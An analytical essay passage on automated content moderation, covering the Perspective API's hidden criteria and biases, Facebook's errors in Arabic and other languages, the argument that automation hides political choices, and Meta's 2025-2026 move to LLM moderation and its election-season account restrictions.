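Perspective nevertheless became a standard tool. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* used it in their comment sections. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with Perspective, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, 61 used it to evaluate such models, and 18 were critiques.

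Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of that definition. Perspective's scores therefore reflected a broader idea of toxicity than the public one, a small but clear case of hidden criteria.

The model also changed while people were relying on it. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a full public log, and announced updates only in a user group, which it said couldn't cover them all. In a 2023 study discussed by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore a well-known collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also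 changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark.

The later version may well have been better, since a classifier has to be updated for new slurs and coded language. But nobody could tell from two scores whether a comment section had become more polite or Jigsaw had changed the model. A website that kept the same threshold could also have started accepting comments it used to reject.

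According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, and missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups. Some of these are plain errors, unlike the removals in the invented case above. Perspective's public interface let researchers measure the differences, but they couldn't explain them because Jigsaw hadn't documented who the annotators were or how they had labelled the data.

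These failures don't show that Perspective was worse than other systems. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published an unusual amount about it, including evidence of bias, and that critics have no comparable evidence about closed competitors. Most platforms' classifiers could have the same faults without outsiders knowing.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to reproduce old scores or test the model with new sentences. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million short texts from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines. Researchers will be able to use the saved scores to study known disparities, but not to look for ones nobody has thought of yet.

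### Errors across languages

Perspective supported 18 languages, but not equally well. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In another study they cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A website using any single threshold between those scores would have caught the English insult and missed the Hindi one.

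EFF writes that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure comes from internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021) dates the documents to late 2020, and news organisations reported on them in October 2021. But an Associated Press story from that month, which MPR News carried as *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), attributes the 77% to human moderators. Both accounts can be right only if the figure covers the whole moderation process, so it is poor evidence about the software alone.

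The percentage is also ambiguous. Facebook can't have flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts as terrorism, or Arabic speakers could hardly have used the site. The figure more likely means that 77% of the posts Facebook acted on as terrorist content were harmless. That would be a terrible result, but we would need a matching figure for English to measure how unequal the treatment was.

Other parts of the leak give clearer evidence of a problem with the software. According to one document, Facebook relied too heavily on AI filters in the Middle East, causing "a lot of false positives". The company also found that nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed were wrong, though people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. In other places the systems missed too much. Facebook lacked filters for Hindi and Bengali, and it had no collection of slurs used in Afghanistan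 from which to build one. Speakers of poorly supported languages can therefore lose harmless posts while abuse stays up.

Human review doesn't necessarily solve this, because reviewers may be relying on a faulty machine translation. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes another leaked document, according to which Facebook translated posts by machine so that English-speaking reviewers could judge them. The study found a statistically significant difference between two groups in whether they thought the same content was permissible, and it warns against relying on such translations.

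More training data would help only if the labels were good. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistencies and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke them. The reports required by European law will show little about how accurate moderation is in these languages, because Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems for each official language of the member states, and neither Arabic nor Kiswahili is one of them.

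## Whether automation hides political choices

Depoliticisation, the third risk that Gorwa and colleagues describe, could make the other two harder to fix. Audits can reduce secrecy and better rules can reduce unfairness, but people demand these remedies only if they notice that there is something to argue about. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rules about what people may say are political choices, because people with different values and interests disagree about them.
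2. People challenge these choices when they can see that somebody is making them.
3. Automation makes enforcement look neutral, and people notice it less as it works better.
4. A perfectly accurate system would therefore bury the choices deeper than a clumsy one.

Gorwa and colleagues make much of this argument by asking what happens if the public pays less attention to moderation once software makes unpleasant speech largely invisible. A warning like this is hard to refute, but some steps in its reasoning are weaker than others.

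### Terrorists and spam filters

In 2019 Facebook boasted that it proactively removed 99.6% of terrorist propaganda. Gorwa and colleagues object that this number leaves out the political question of who counts as a terrorist. Facebook published takedown figures only for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. It didn't say in its reports whether it also automatically blocked support for more contested organisations, such as Kurdish or Kashmiri separatist groups.

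Suppose Facebook had added a Kurdish separatist group to its list. Its software might have found posts supporting listed groups as well as before, and the company could have reported the same 99.6%, but thousands of people could no longer have posted things that Facebook had allowed the day before.

The number is also less impressive than it sounds, because Facebook calculated this kind of rate only from the posts it acted on. It was the share of those posts that Facebook had found before any user reported them. If users had uploaded 20,000 pieces of propaganda and Facebook had removed 10,000, finding 9,960 of these itself, the rate would have been 99.6% even with half the propaganda still online.

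The paper's other illustration is spam. Whether an email is unsolicited depends on context, since one person may have signed up for a newsletter that another never wanted. Filters now make this judgement so well that most people have stopped thinking about it, and Gorwa and colleagues fear that the same could happen with speech.

Spam filtering is a weak analogy for hate speech moderation because nearly everyone who uses a spam filter wants it to work and can check the spam folder to see what it caught. Hate speech rules restrict people who often reject them, and other users can't see the removed posts. Even spam filters become controversial when they affect politics. In 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google, accusing Gmail of sending the committee's fundraising emails to spam folders. A judge dismissed the suit the following year.

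A better example would be a rule that people fought over, then forgot once software enforced it well. Copyright doesn't fit, because upload filters were one of the most disputed parts of the EU's Copyright Directive even though YouTube had by then checked uploads automatically for more than ten years. Copyright isn't a clean counterexample either, because people still had reason to complain about overblocking.

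### Whether people would stop noticing

Human moderation was also hidden. For years, platforms said little about the contractors who reviewed posts or the detailed rules they followed. Gorwa and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that automation could "re-obscure" the politics of moderation, comparing it with the short period in which outsiders had begun to see how moderation worked.

Much of what outsiders learned in that period came from contractors who talked to journalists and employees who leaked documents. If a platform replaces thousands of reviewers with software, fewer people will be able to reveal how it applies its rules. This is a better reason to expect renewed secrecy than the one Gorwa and colleagues emphasise, that software seems scientifically impartial next to a fallible human moderator. Many people distrust software, so a company can't count on them to accept automated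 decisions as neutral.

Whether people stop noticing moderation also depends on who they are. Readers rarely know what a filter has removed, so their interest may well fade. But people who lose a post or an account usually find out at once, and the Digital Services Act now entitles users in the EU to a statement of reasons. The danger that moderation will go unnoticed is greater when the affected group is small or when the platform only shows posts to fewer people, which the people who posted them may never discover.

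Perfect accuracy could even draw attention to the rules. When a removal embarrasses a platform today, the company can apologise for a mistake instead of defending the rule. If its software never made mistakes, it would have to say that its rules required the removal, and people would argue about whether they should. There would be fewer complaints, but a larger share of them would be about politics. Gorwa and colleagues consider only the first effect, and it is unclear which would be larger.

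LLMs complicate the argument further because a platform could publish the policy it gives them. Critics could then compare versions and ask why a sentence had changed, which would make the political choices easier to see than in most earlier systems.

However, a company can keep its prompt secret, and a published policy doesn't fully determine the model's decisions. LLMs make it easier for a company to be open about its rules, but they don't give it a reason to be. A law could, by requiring platforms to publish the text their models apply.

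### Other reasons why accuracy isn't enough

Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, doubts that platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively. Platforms justify AI by pointing to their size. Gillespie answers that this size comes from a pursuit of growth that nobody has to accept, and suggests that some platforms may be too big. Gorwa and colleagues instead treat automation as here to stay and ask what it will do to public debate.

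His argument is more radical and harder to act on, because a regulator can demand an error rate from Facebook much more easily than it can make Facebook smaller. A hundred smaller platforms would still need rules about speech, though users who disliked one platform's rules could move to another.

Llansó (2020) argues in *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem* that filters impose a prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone can hear it. Human rights law is especially strict about such restrictions. More accurate filters wouldn't solve this problem, because every user would still need the software's approval before speaking.

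Llansó's objection to blocking posts before publication is distinct from the concern about depoliticisation, as the Christchurch video shows. Facebook blocked most copies before they went up, but there was little political disagreement about the video to hide. If a platform openly debated a controversial rule and then secretly changed it, depoliticisation would be a problem even if the platform only removed posts after publication. Llansó's argument is most convincing where a government requires filters, because human rights law mainly binds governments.

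Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, separates easy cases from hard ones. Accuracy, speed and transparency are sensible goals for easy cases. Hard cases have no answer that everyone accepts, so Huang thinks a platform should instead aim for legitimacy by giving good reasons and letting users take part. LLMs could help by identifying hard cases, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users participate.

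Huang is thus more hopeful than Gorwa and colleagues, and thinks the technology could open moderation to debate. The weakness in Huang's proposal is that an LLM could class a contested removal as easy, and the user may then never get the fuller reasons and participation that Huang recommends for hard cases. Deciding which cases are hard is also a political choice that few users would see.

### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

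Meta has changed its rules and its software since January 2025, when it promised more speech and fewer mistakes. Some of the changes were plainly political. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, Meta dropped restrictions on some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people. It also moved moderation teams from California to Texas to counter the perception that they had a liberal bias.

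Meta also made a change that looked technical. Its automated systems would look only for severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and the company would review milder ones only if users reported them. Platformer wrote that this "sounds boring but might be the most important change of all". If so, it fits the depoliticisation argument well, because a software setting affected speech more than the rewritten rules, which were easier to argue about. But Meta had announced the change, and at least one publication explained why it mattered.

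In 2025 Meta also wrote that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors and introduce more advanced AI systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as LLMs. People would still play a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

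Meta stressed that its Community Standards weren't changing as part of this shift. But a new reviewer can change what a rule means in practice without changing its wording. If human reviewers let most sarcastic insults pass and an LLM removes them, users face a stricter rule. A company may announce only "fewer mistakes" without telling users that the rule has become stricter, and it may not know this itself.

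By June 2026, LLMs had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, attributes this figure to the *Financial Times*, along with a goal of at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, misstates the goal as a share of staff. Both figures are shares of review work, and they exclude posts that software already handled without human review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the savings could reach billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the motive and says the models do better work.

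### Errors during the 2026 elections

In October 2026 Meta wrongly restricted several political accounts. One dispute concerned Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro. On 10 October Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring Bolsonaro. According to Wallace, the campaign said Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also complained that Meta's translation software had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Bolsonaro.

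The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Electoral prosecutors replied that the errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign then said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the run-off on 25 October, and by early November the court hadn't decided whether to fine Meta.

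On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a day of action to encourage early voting. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. According to Wallace, he said the next day that security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's model Claude reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Stone said this resembled bot traffic, so Meta's "automated protections" took the account offline by mistake (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). Meta apologised, but the organisers said the explanation didn't "add up".

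Ten days later, Instagram suspended a page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. Instagram's notice cited its "account integrity" rules without giving details, and the page came back after about an hour. McMorris (2026) reported in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* that Meta had not publicly explained the suspension as of 29 October. On 3 November, Wallace reported that Meta blamed its automated systems in this case too.

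The Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on the Brazilian and No Kings cases on 20 October. It described the problem with Lula's advertising accounts as overenforcement of Meta's fraud policies and said that expert reviewers should have handled it. It also asked why No Kings wasn't in Meta's cross-check programme, in which a person reviews certain decisions about important accounts before they take effect. The Board concluded that Meta still had work to do to keep its 2025 promise.

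Systems that look for bots, fraud and fake accounts are closely related to spam filters. Few people defend fraud, but the disputes quickly became political because of whose accounts Meta restricted and when. These cases are poor evidence about LLM moderation, since none of Meta's reported explanations includes an LLM judging whether a post broke a speech rule. Staff cuts may have contributed by leaving fewer people to catch the errors, but that is a guess.

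Gorwa and colleagues worried that a system without errors would hide political choices, but calling a restriction a technical error can hide them too. Even if Meta's explanations are all true, somebody at Meta decides which accounts get human review before a takedown, and people can reasonably dispute a decision to leave out a protest movement just before an election.

The automation didn't work very well in this case. Within a few weeks, a court, prosecutors, two presidential campaigns and a protest movement were all disputing how Meta enforced its rules. This shows that automation can become a political issue, but not that Gorwa and colleagues were wrong, because they predicted that attention would fade when systems worked smoothly. Testing that prediction would require a contested rule that software enforces with few errors. Researchers could then check whether people argued about the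 rule less than before and, if so, whether they had come to agree with it or had just stopped noticing it.

### Employees' fears and Meta's figures

In November 2026 Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* about the company's move to AI, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, that the software often misunderstood posts, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

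Some Meta employees also feared that opaque AI could obscure contentious decisions, according to bdnews24.com's summary of the same reporting, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Their fear is close to what Gorwa and colleagues predicted, and they can see more of Meta's systems than outsiders can. But they are anonymous, and the summary includes no example of Meta disguising a political decision this way.

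The bdnews24.com summary also reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase is worrying, but it could partly reflect more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the counts don't show how many takedowns were wrong.

Meta replied that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". This answers an accusation of bias, but not the employees' worry about opacity, which is that outsiders couldn't tell a biased decision from a mistake. Meta also said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

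If that is an error rate, the models make 87 mistakes where people would have made 100. The total could still rise, because with 20% more decisions the models would make about 104. The improvement may also vary widely between areas. In March, Meta had reported over 60% fewer mistakes in detecting adult sexual solicitation, so in some other areas the models may be only slightly better than people, or worse. A mistake in such a test presumably means a departure from Meta's own rules, so the figure, like Facebook's 99.6%, could stay the same if Meta adopted very different rules.

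The Oversight Board began a study of LLM moderation in October. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists possible benefits, such as better explanations for users and less psychological harm to reviewers, and risks, such as bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its system, so the Board may be able to check claims that the public can't. The Board has asked for comments on how to audit such systems and explain their decisions to users. An audit that only counted mistakes would leave Meta's rules unexamined, so it would miss the political choices that Gorwa and colleagues feared people would stop noticing.
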